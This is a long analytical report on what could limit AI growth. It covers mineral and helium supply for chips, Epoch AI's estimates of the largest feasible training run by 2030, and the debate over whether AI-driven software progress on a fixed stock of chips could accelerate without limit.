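The world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, over a thousand times the yearly output. That is enough to supply data centres for a very long time, but buyers need refined metal, which few plants produce.

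### By-products and the few plants that refine them

A tonne of bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium. At the average US import price in 2023, $365 a kilogram, that gallium would be worth about $18 if a refinery recovered all of it. Companies therefore mine bauxite for its aluminium, and some refineries extract the gallium as a by-product.

Output of the main metal limits the supply of a by-product, but actual supply can be far below that limit. The gallium produced in 2025 corresponds to 18 million tonnes of bauxite, while the world mines several hundred million tonnes a year, so most of the gallium goes to waste. Refiners could produce much more without opening new mines if they installed the equipment to recover it.

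Germanium is mostly a by-product of zinc, so a rise in its price may not be enough to reopen a mine. Mines in Tennessee whose zinc ore contains germanium closed in November 2023 (USGS, *Zinc*, 2026). The average European price of germanium then rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025 (Tolcin, *Germanium*, 2026), but the mines stayed shut, presumably because they depend mainly on income from zinc.

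China dominates gallium production largely because its industrial policies drove competitors out of the market, according to *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (Hart and Funaiole, 2026). Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped producing new gallium between 2013 and 2016. The market is also tiny. At the 2023 import price, the whole 2025 output would have been worth about $330 million, roughly the cost of the H100 chips for 19 megawatts of capacity. Anyone investing in new production would face Chinese plants that can make 1,600 tonnes a year, far more than they sell.

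Rare earths have a similar problem. Deposits exist in many countries, but few plants can do the difficult processing, as the supply-chain analyst Andy Leyland explains in Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026). Even copper refining is partly concentrated, since China mines only 8% of the world's copper but refines almost half.

### What China's export controls did

In August 2023 China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, and in December 2024 it banned exports of both to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Exporters still need licences and still may not supply American military users, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension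 period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

China exported 36.7 tonnes of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023 and 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025. The figures for gallium conflict. Hart and Funaiole find that exports of unwrought gallium fell by 94% in 2025, while Asian Metal's *Gallium Industry Annual Report 2025* reports that gallium metal exports rose by 20.6%. The two sources may be counting different customs categories.

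In April 2026 gallium cost a record $1,850 a kilogram outside China, three times its price at the start of 2025, but the price inside China had hardly moved. In June a supplier to Japan's electronics industry got $2,925 a kilogram, according to *Γάλλιο* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Chinese producers had about 110 tonnes in stock at the end of 2025, twelve times what the rest of the world made that year. The shortage outside China therefore resulted from export policy rather than a lack of metal.

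American manufacturers still reported using 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, slightly more than the year before. Imports more than doubled to 25 tonnes, mostly from countries such as Germany and Japan that recover gallium from chip-factory waste. Some of it may have been Chinese gallium shipped through other countries. The ban raised costs in its first year but did not force American factories to cut their total use. Use may have fallen in 2026, since the steepest price rises came after the period these figures cover.

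### The helium shock of 2026

Helium comes out of the ground with natural gas, so a producer that stops extracting gas also stops producing helium. Qatar supplied 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025 (Goodin, 2026, *Helium and Rare Gases*). It halted production at its Ras Laffan gas complex in early March 2026 after Iranian strikes. The war also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships nearly all its helium.

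Chip factories use helium to cool wafers, carry reactive gases and find leaks in vacuum chambers. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that none of these uses has a workable substitute and that prices rose by 40 to 100%. South Korea had bought nearly 65% of its helium from Qatar the year before, according to Jacobs in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*. Taiwan got nearly 88% of its imported helium and other rare gases from Qatar, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

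Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* reported that the American supplier Airgas told one customer to expect at most half its usual helium deliveries. Damage at Ras Laffan has cut Qatar's yearly helium exports by 14%, and repairs could take up to five years. China temporarily banned helium exports in July, according to Hsiao's *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears* (2026).

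Still, AI chip production kept growing. In March, TSMC had said it expected no significant short-term effect, and SK Hynix had said it had enough helium in stock. Given the 16 weeks from wafer to shipment, many of the TPUs Broadcom shipped in its record third quarter must have been manufactured after the strikes. By July, the United States had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

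Chipmakers can also outbid other users for helium. In the United States, balloons and airships use 17% of it, as much as semiconductors, optical fibres and controlled atmospheres combined. So losing a third of the world's supply was a much smaller problem for chip factories than it sounds, at least for the first six months.

### Whether minerals could stop AI

The best-known warning is about copper. S&P Global's *Copper supply gap to widen 24% by 2040 as electrification accelerates* (2026) forecasts that demand will reach 42 million tonnes in 2040 and exceed supply by 10 million tonnes, even with recycling more than doubling. S&P Global calls the shortfall a "systemic risk" for industry. Home thinks gallium and germanium are more likely than copper to limit AI's growth.

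If copper ran short, its price would rise until some buyers used less. AI companies would be among the last to cut back. Copper reached a record price of $14,500 a tonne in January 2026, according to *RANKED* (2026). At that price, the copper for a megawatt costs $435,000, while the H100 chips for the same megawatt cost nearly $18 million. Seven kilograms of gallium cost about $20,000 even at the June price, so a tenfold increase, which a maker of cheap LED lamps could not absorb, would add only about 1% to the chip bill.

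This works as long as somebody is willing to sell, so it does not help when a government refuses export licences. Home also doubts that technology companies would always win against the Pentagon or buyers for a European stockpile.

Copper is the easiest raw material to replace. Aluminium can replace it in power cables, and optical fibre could save 4 or 5 tonnes of copper per megawatt. Nvidia also proposes to distribute power inside data centres at 800 volts, which would let a wire of the same thickness carry 157% more power. But optical fibres contain germanium, and power electronics increasingly use gallium nitride, so saving copper may increase demand for scarcer metals.

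The minor metals are harder to replace. One optics company halved its germanium use in 18 months, though others say changing the material means redesigning the product. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in some chips, but it was also in short supply in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip material prices double* (2026).

Recycling can supply little of the metal for an industry that grows this fast. If the amount of equipment added grows 1.8-fold each year and equipment lasts five years, the equipment scrapped in a given year contains only about 5% of the metal that new equipment needs. Copper scrap from old buildings and cars helps, because those stocks are much larger. Gallium has no such reserve, because the United States recovers it from factory waste but not from discarded products.

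New supply of gallium could come fairly soon, because the ore already passes through refineries. The Greek company METLEN aims to produce 50 tonnes a year by 2028. S&P expects eight announced projects to raise capacity outside China from about 5 tonnes to 386 by 2030, although buyers outside China would still depend on it for 65% of their gallium. Some of these plants may need a guaranteed minimum price to survive if cheap Chinese metal returns to the market. Under the sorting rule, the gallium shortage counts as a limit of time, with substantial relief about four years away.

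New copper supply takes much longer. A new mine needs 17 to 23 years on average, according to BriefGlance's *The Coming Copper Crisis* (2026), so a project that starts now might produce its first copper between 2043 and 2049. World mine output did not grow between 2024 and 2025. Until new mines open, additional copper has to come from projects already under way, expansions of existing mines, scrap, and users who give up some of theirs. That is probably enough for an industry that needs 3% of the total, but an energy system many times larger than today's could not get its copper by outbidding other buyers.

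## The largest training run possible by 2030

Minerals will probably not limit AI's growth before 2030, and Epoch AI left them out when it estimated in August 2024 how large a single training run could be by then. In a training run, computers use a large body of text and other data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The largest runs use tens of thousands of chips on one task for months, so they face limits that smaller jobs avoid.

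If training computation kept growing fourfold a year, the largest runs would grow from the 4e25 FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B to about 2e29 FLOP in 2030. That is 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 probably took, which was about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 took. Epoch AI examined whether there would be enough supplies for such a run. For each of four constraints, it estimated the supply in 2030, the share one company could get where companies compete for it, and the largest run this would allow. It assumed a run would last two to nine months.

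Most of these inputs were uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each a range of likely values and sampled from these ranges many times. It linked inputs that tend to move together, such as data centre growth and chip production growth, so when one was fast in a sample, the other usually was too. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals, so Epoch AI saw a one in five chance of a result outside them.

| Constraint | Supply or delay in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
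|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | at least 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Together, the constraints would allow a run of about 2e29 FLOP, just enough for the trend to continue to 2030. Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs first and chips second, but the evidence for that order is weak because the ranges for power and chips overlap from 1e29 to 2e30 FLOP. Epoch AI also thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because many more companies can build power stations than advanced chip factories.

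### Power and chips for a single run

A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times the size of the Llama run, but it should need much less than 5,000 times the power. Epoch AI found that the computation AI chips do per watt had risen by 28% a year, which would make them about four times as efficient by 2030. Calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would double their efficiency again. Training runs had also been getting 20% longer each year, so a run in 2030 would last three times as long as the Llama run. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 208 times Llama's 27 megawatts. That is 5.6 gigawatts, which Epoch AI rounds to 6.

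Doing the same computation over a longer run takes less power but no less energy, so the estimate of 6 gigawatts depends on the assumption that companies will wait seven months for a model.

Epoch AI based its estimate of the supply on the capacity of all American data centres, which was roughly 40 gigawatts in 2024. If that capacity grew by 15% a year, it would reach 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other internet services would use 60, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company might own a third of that and put 80% of its share, about 8 gigawatts, into one run.

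A company that can afford the chips could also pay for new power stations. Epoch AI calculated that gas plants and their fuel would add about 20% to the cost of a cluster of H100s and about 40% to the cost of its successor in 2030. The increase is larger in 2030 because chips become cheaper faster than they become more energy-efficient. But new transmission lines take about ten years, so Epoch AI assumed no more power than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting.

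Running at 40% of their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 million H100 chips could do 2e29 FLOP in six months. Epoch AI's central estimate was that one company could have 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The range around this estimate is wide because chip production might grow by anywhere from 30% to 100% a year.

### Data, a fifth constraint

Larger models need more training data. Developers often follow the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model. Under this rule, a given amount of computation produces the best model when there are about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with N parameters needs 20N tokens and 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. Doubling the data therefore allows a model twice as large and a run with four times the computation.

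Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. This is enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters using 7.5e28 FLOP, less than half of what the trend requires. The internet also holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second is worth 22 tokens, the total rises to 940 trillion tokens, which would allow about 2.7e29 FLOP. The figure of 22 is little more than a guess, though, and Epoch AI considered anything from 2 to 290 plausible. This uncertainty is one reason the range for data is the widest in the table.

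Models can also generate training data for other models. Suppose a model with N parameters generates the data for a new model with √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters and ten times as much training computation. Generating a token normally takes 2N FLOP. If the old model reasons step by step, using ten times as much computation, its answers become roughly as good as those of a model trained with ten times the computation. Each token then takes 20N FLOP to generate and about 19N FLOP to train on. On this estimate, making up for missing text would roughly double the total computation, and so require more chips and electricity.

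The benefit of training on synthetic data is speculative. It works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer using much less computation than a model needs to produce it. Models that learn too much from the output of other models may also get worse. Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its range for these reasons.

### The latency wall

A language model consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by large tables of parameters, called matrices, and passes the result to the next layer. Training sends a batch of text forward through all the layers and compares the model's predictions with the actual text. A second pass, backward through the layers, calculates how each parameter should change. The computer then updates the parameters and can begin the next batch.

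Many chips can work in parallel on one multiplication or on different parts of a batch. But each piece of text must pass through the model's layers in order, and each new batch must wait for the update from the previous one. A training run therefore takes at least the minimum time per layer multiplied by the number of layers and the number of batches.

Each layer takes a minimum time because some small delays remain however many chips are used. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) reports a measured minimum of about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for one matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 chip. Epoch AI adds 9.2 microseconds for chips in the same server to combine their results, for a total of 13.7. Each layer has four multiplications that must run in sequence, and training passes through each layer twice, so each batch takes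 at least eight times 13.7, or about 110, microseconds per layer.

Epoch AI applied this to a model with 700 trillion parameters, which needs 1.4e16 training tokens under the Chinchilla rule. That is 233 million batches of 60 million tokens, the batch size GPT-4 reportedly used. A nine-month run leaves about a tenth of a second for each batch, enough for about 900 layers at 110 microseconds per layer, or 840 at Epoch AI's rounded figure of 120.

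This calculation therefore holds only if a model of this size has about 880 layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a formula to the models behind the Chinchilla rule, in which the number of layers is 0.088 × N^0.27, where N is the number of parameters. It gives about 900 layers for 700 trillion parameters and 120 for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. This is a long extrapolation, and there is little research on how many layers a model needs. If half as many layers were enough, the limit would be considerably higher.

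With 880 layers, the largest possible run is 120N², or about 6e31 FLOP, 300 times the run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. But a run this large would have to spread each multiplication over many servers, and messages would take longer to pass through the switches between them. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI puts the delay at 50 microseconds per multiplication, or 400 microseconds per layer, which reduces the largest possible run to 7e30 FLOP. Lengthening the delay less than fourfold reduces the largest run more than eightfold because a smaller model also needs less data.

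### How large a batch can usefully be

Larger batches would raise the limit, since the run would need fewer updates. Each batch is used to estimate how the parameters should change, and a larger batch makes the estimate more accurate because random differences between texts average out. Beyond some batch size, adding more text hardly improves the estimate.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe this with a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. An update based on a batch of b tokens reduces the model's error by

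ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + c/b),

where ΔL_max is the reduction from an infinitely large batch and c is the critical batch size. If b is far below c, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update, so the run finishes in about half as many steps with hardly any extra computation. At b = c, an update achieves half the maximum. Doubling the batch from there raises this to two-thirds, which means twice the computation for a third more progress. With a batch ten times the critical size, an update achieves 91% of the maximum and each token contributes very little.

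The critical batch size grows during training and is larger for better models, because the better a model is, the more examples it takes to find out how it could still improve. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of the computation, so a run 1,000 times larger could use batches about three times larger. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported growth closer to the cube root, which would allow batches ten times larger. Many of their models had received more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so it is unclear whether the result holds for models trained on the recommended amount.

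The choice between these two assumptions matters more than almost any improvement in hardware, as the next limit illustrates.

### Chips that wait for data

A run may become wasteful long before latency makes it impossible. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ steps of arithmetic, but only about 3n² numbers move between the chip and its memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 can do about 299 such steps, at 8-bit precision, in the time it takes to move one byte. The matrices therefore need about 900 rows and columns to keep the chip busy. When more chips share the work, each gets a smaller piece, and if n falls to 450, the chip spends half its time waiting for data. Links between servers are much slower than those between a chip and its memory, so work split across servers needs even larger pieces.

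Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated these effects and conclude that H100s become noticeably less productive in three-month runs above about 2e28 FLOP, the point at which chips fall below 80% of the performance that a single chip can sustain. For sparse models, in which each token uses only part of the parameters, the threshold is 7e28 FLOP. Both figures are well below the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible. Epoch AI wrote in a note that it expected the imbalance between memory and arithmetic to limit training before latency does on current hardware, but it did not include this imbalance among its four constraints.

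The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's equations, the limit rises with the square of the run's duration, so over nine months it would be about 1.8e29 FLOP. Adding chips beyond the limit also still increases the amount of useful work done. In a typical case, each chip's productivity is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of chips, so with eight times as many chips, each would do half as much useful work and the cluster would do four times as much. The shadow price of a chip therefore falls beyond the limit, but it reaches zero only at the latency wall, where one more chip does not make the run any faster.

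Better links between chips would also raise the three-month limit. It would rise from 2e28 to 4e29 FLOP if the fast connections within an H100 server could join any number of chips, and to 5e31 if latency also fell to a tenth of its current level. Nvidia's current racks already connect 72 chips this way instead of 8.

Assuming DeepSeek's faster growth in batch size raises Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit further, to 3e33 FLOP, although they call this assumption "rather optimistic". At an H100's 1.7e-12 joules per FLOP, a run that large would use as much electricity as the United States generates in about 340 years. In that case, energy would stop the growth of training long before data movement or latency did.

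### Training at several sites

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometre of optical fibre. If chips 10 kilometres apart shared every multiplication, each message would take at least 50 microseconds longer, several times the 13.7 microseconds that a multiplication takes within one server, so chips that share multiplications have to stay close together. Chips that work on different parts of a batch can be much further apart, because each site can hold its own copy of the model and the sites need to combine their updates only once, at the end of the batch.

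Epoch AI tested this idea on a fibre loop of 11,000 kilometres that connects the main data centre regions of the United States. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round, and the sites need two rounds to combine their updates and share the result. This allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. A run of 2e29 FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens needs only about 14 million, so the size of the country is not a serious obstacle.

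The amount of data that sites must exchange is a bigger problem. To train a model with 16 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, every site must send about 256 trillion bits per update. A single modern switch, which handles 51.2 trillion bits a second, takes 5 seconds to do that, which limits a 300-day run to 3e28 FLOP. This limit rises in proportion to the capacity of the links. Epoch AI expected capacities of 4,000 to 20,000 trillion bits a second by 2030, enough for 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

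These links would cost far less than the chips, which would cost around $200 billion for a 2e29 run. A 6,000-kilometre transatlantic cable with a capacity of 200 trillion bits a second cost $165 million. At the same price per kilometre, the whole loop would cost about $6 billion at the lower of the two capacities, though cables on land may cost more. Spreading a run over several sites therefore looks like a good way round a local power shortage, and Google has already used more than one data centre to train its Gemini Ultra model.

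### How the forecast has fared

By late 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of the power supply looked too low. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), by the electricity industry research institute EPRI, projects that data centres will use 9 to 17% of American electricity in 2030. Epoch AI expected 90 gigawatts of capacity, which at about half use on average would consume around 9% of the electricity generated in 2023, the bottom of the new range. S&P Global reports that in August 2025 EPRI and Epoch AI jointly estimated that AI alone might need more than 50 gigawatts by 2030, compared with 30 in the earlier study.

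Chip production is close to the forecast. All the AI chips sold up to early 2026 equaled about 15 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that installed capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach about 420 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2030. A company that used 26% of them for one run, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024, would have about 110 million, slightly more than the central estimate. The memory shortage could still slow this growth.

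The assumption about duration has proved less accurate. *AI in 2030* cites reports that the largest runs have settled at around two months. Long runs are at a disadvantage because a competitor that starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Without the factor of three for duration, the efficiency gain is 8-fold instead of 24-fold, and a run of 2e29 FLOP needs 17 gigawatts instead of 6.

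This explains why newer forecasts give higher power but no more computation. *AI in 2030* forecasts that the largest runs of 2030 will use about 1e29 FLOP and 10 gigawatts. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint paper by EPRI and Epoch AI, projects 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. The low end follows from extending the trend of 2.1-fold annual growth from 100 megawatts, which the largest runs had exceeded by 2025. Shorter runs also lower the data-movement limit, from 2e28 FLOP for a three-month run on a cluster of H100s to about 9e27 FLOP for a two-month run.

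A company would also have to use a far larger share of the world's chips for one run than it does now. The 2024 study assumed that a run would use 26% of installed AI capacity, but according to a note in *AI in 2030*, the largest runs used about 2.5%. A run of 2e29 FLOP in two months would take about 48 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of the 420 million. Enough chips would exist, but the company would have to take them away from paying customers or other research.

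Serving users already takes 60 to 80% of the computing at large AI developers, and Epoch AI expects the computing used for training and for serving users to keep growing together. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for serving users. If ten times more training lets a model do the same work with a tenth of the computation, the developer needs 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. Neglecting either one raises the total, so developers have a reason to keep the two at a similar size.

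Because the largest training run uses a small share of installed capacity, training computation can grow faster than chip production for a few years. It has grown four- to fivefold a year, about twice as fast as installed capacity, which has grown 2.3-fold a year. At that pace, the largest run's share could rise from 2.5% to 26% in about three and a half years. From around 2029, training runs of constant length could grow only as fast as the stock of chips, unless one company came to own more than a third of that stock.

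### Reinforcement learning and the order of the steps

The 2024 study mainly dealt with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing data. Developers now also use large amounts of computation for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve a problem, a program or another model scores the answer, and training makes successful answers more likely. Epoch AI cites a prediction that training after pre-training could soon take as much computation as pre-training. This later training also reduces the need for human text. For this stage, DeepSeek's R1 model used an estimated few tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and solutions and generated trillions of tokens from them.

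Each update in reinforcement learning takes a longer chain of steps than one in pre-training, because the model has to write its answers one token at a time. Pre-training text already exists, so chips can process all its tokens at once. In a model with 100 layers and a delay of 13.7 microseconds per multiplication, a pre-training update takes at least 11 milliseconds. Writing a token takes half as long, because it needs only the forward pass, but an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 55 seconds. Two months is enough time for about 480 million pre-training updates, but only about 96,000 rounds of writing and updating.

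Developers can partly avoid this delay by having thousands of copies of the model write answers at once, and by letting some chips continue writing with slightly outdated parameters while others calculate the update. How much this helps again depends on the critical batch size, here the number of answers the model can usefully learn from in one update. The wait is longer if the model has to run programs or experiments to test its answer. If each task takes an hour, only about 1,460 sequential rounds fit into two months.

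Distance matters less, however, because a site that only generates answers does not have to exchange data with other sites while it runs. A billion tokens of finished text take up a few gigabytes, compared with 16,000 gigabytes for the 16 trillion parameters in the earlier example. Each site needs a new copy of the parameters from time to time, but the links can be much slower than those for pre-training. Epoch AI therefore expects this kind of work to favour training at several sites, which would let developers put it wherever they can get power.

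## Growth from better software on a fixed stock of chips

The forecasts for 2030 assume that AI companies keep buying chips. A company can also get more out of the chips it already owns by improving its software, and AI systems now do part of that work. If these systems took over most of AI research while the number of chips, the power supply and the floor space stayed fixed, better software would make them more capable or cheaper to run, and they would then improve the software again. Forecasters use the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating in this way without new hardware.

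Progress from better software can be measured in effective compute, which is computing capacity multiplied by the gain from that software. If a new method trains an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, effective compute rises tenfold on the same chips.

### How much room is left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude and more efficient chips could raise it by 2 to 6. The paper is a self-described rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. It also estimates how far chip production could grow, but this case holds the number of chips fixed.

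The estimate for chips starts from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3e20 bit erasures per joule. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers turns two numbers into one, so it has to erase at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate results, which gives a ceiling of 3e19 FLOP per joule. Chips now reach about 1e13, which leaves a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. The lower figure of 2 orders comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that present chip technology could still improve about 200-fold.

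Both the current efficiency and the physical limit in this estimate are uncertain. Counting the power for its share of servers and cooling, an H100 performs only about 1.2e12 8-bit FLOP per joule, which would leave 7.4 orders of magnitude for improvement. But a real multiplying circuit discards many intermediate bits, and if a FLOP took 1,000 erasures instead of 10, the possible improvement would shrink by 2 orders of magnitude. Either way, the gains require new chips. A company could replace its old chips without using more power or floor space, but it would have to wait for a factory to make the new ones.

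Software can improve without new factories, but its limit is much harder to estimate. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime learning takes 1e24 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about 30 years, and compares this with 1e29 FLOP to train an imagined GPT-6. If a FLOP is as useful in the model as in the brain, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently, so software could improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude. It could probably also surpass the brain, since people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution had to work within biological limits. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

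The figure of 1e29 FLOP assumes that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to reach that figure only around 2030. If training computation has grown fourfold a year since Llama 3.1 405B, the largest runs of 2026 use about 6e26 FLOP. If a model trained with that much computation could already match a human researcher, the gap to the brain would be less than 3 orders of magnitude, and the total room for software improvement would be 7 to 13. The figure for the brain is just as uncertain, because nobody has found a way to measure how many FLOP its activity is equivalent to.

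The estimate of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain comes from interviews. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors explained that the people interviewed had guessed how large the gains might be. The author called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the range should be much wider.

Even so, something else would probably limit growth before it reached this ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that pre-training software becomes three times as efficient each year. At that pace, efficiency would take 25 years to improve by 12 orders of magnitude and about 15 years to improve by 7.

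### Improvements that only pay on large runs

Past software progress may be a poor guide to progress on a fixed stock of chips, because it happened while companies were adding chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency improved by a factor of tens of thousands for developers at the frontier, but by far less for those who trained small models. Two of the main innovations were the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data. Both save a larger share of computation in larger training runs.

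With a fixed stock of chips, software improvements soon stop raising capability. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise C until A reaches 100. Beyond that, C stays at 10,000 however good the algorithms become.

Finding software improvements may also take large runs. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale also need the most computing to find and validate. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a larger fixed computing budget could allow substantially larger gains from software, so a company with a very large fixed stock of chips might gain much more than a university.

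Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If they knew the stock would never grow, they would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. We can't tell from the historical record how much they would find.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

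AI research depends on experiments, which need computing. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its products. A million more AI researchers could write a million experiments, but those experiments would have to wait for the same chips. As researchers use up the easy ideas, each new idea tends to take more experiments to find.

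Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let K be the computing available for experiments, L the research labour of people and AI systems, and Y the pace of software progress, with all three equal to 1 today. With equal weights on both inputs,

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. What remains is

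Y = 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) × K.

With unlimited labour, progress is therefore at most 2 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5 and at most 16 times as fast at 0.8. The table gives the pace for finite amounts of labour, with computing unchanged.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
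| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

In the last column, adding researchers does not increase the pace of progress, while doubling the computing doubles it, so chips are the binding constraint. With ten times the labour, the results differ by less than a factor of two across the elasticities. We can therefore learn little about where an acceleration will end by watching only its first stage.

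The ceilings also depend heavily on the weight given to experiments. At an elasticity of 0.8, a weight of 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 16 to about 4, and a weight of 0.3 raises it to about 120. The ceilings limit the pace of progress rather than the level that software can eventually reach. A company held to twice today's pace would still advance, though it would slow down if ideas got harder to find.

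### Attempts to measure the elasticity

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to infer the elasticity from what AI companies bought. If computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that minimises its costs will use more computing per researcher, and the elasticity measures the strength of this response. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 contained 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

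The first calculation gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing and there would be no ceiling on growth. The second assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models, and counts how many of these a company can afford. It gives −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments. The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the frontier became more expensive.

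Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion is possible if the elasticity is above 1 and the returns to research are high enough. If the elasticity is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only when each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If that were so, even a constant number of human researchers would have produced an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

The data are not good enough to choose between the two calculations. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's 90% figure implies that experiments used nine times as much computing as final training. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the estimated elasticity if the true ratio was constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over the decade. The second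 calculation is especially sensitive to such a change.

Ho and Whitfill conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realise. Companies could get a much better answer by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing, although Cunningham and colleagues warn that this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

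### Davidson's reply

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) responds to an argument that Epoch AI based on manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital is 0.7. Davidson reports that estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. He thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible for AI research, because a company with unlimited talent could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its software, whereas a washing machine factory has far less to gain from such work.

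He also points out that the estimates come from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates measure the effect of adding workers and leave out the effect of making them smarter. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they concern the relevant change, an increase in researchers' ability.

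Davidson's best argument is that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. If a new algorithm halves the computation an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many. A critic can answer that, to stay useful, experiments must get larger as the leading models do. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing for ten years, so the number of experiments close to the size of the leading models has fallen, but software progress has not slowed.

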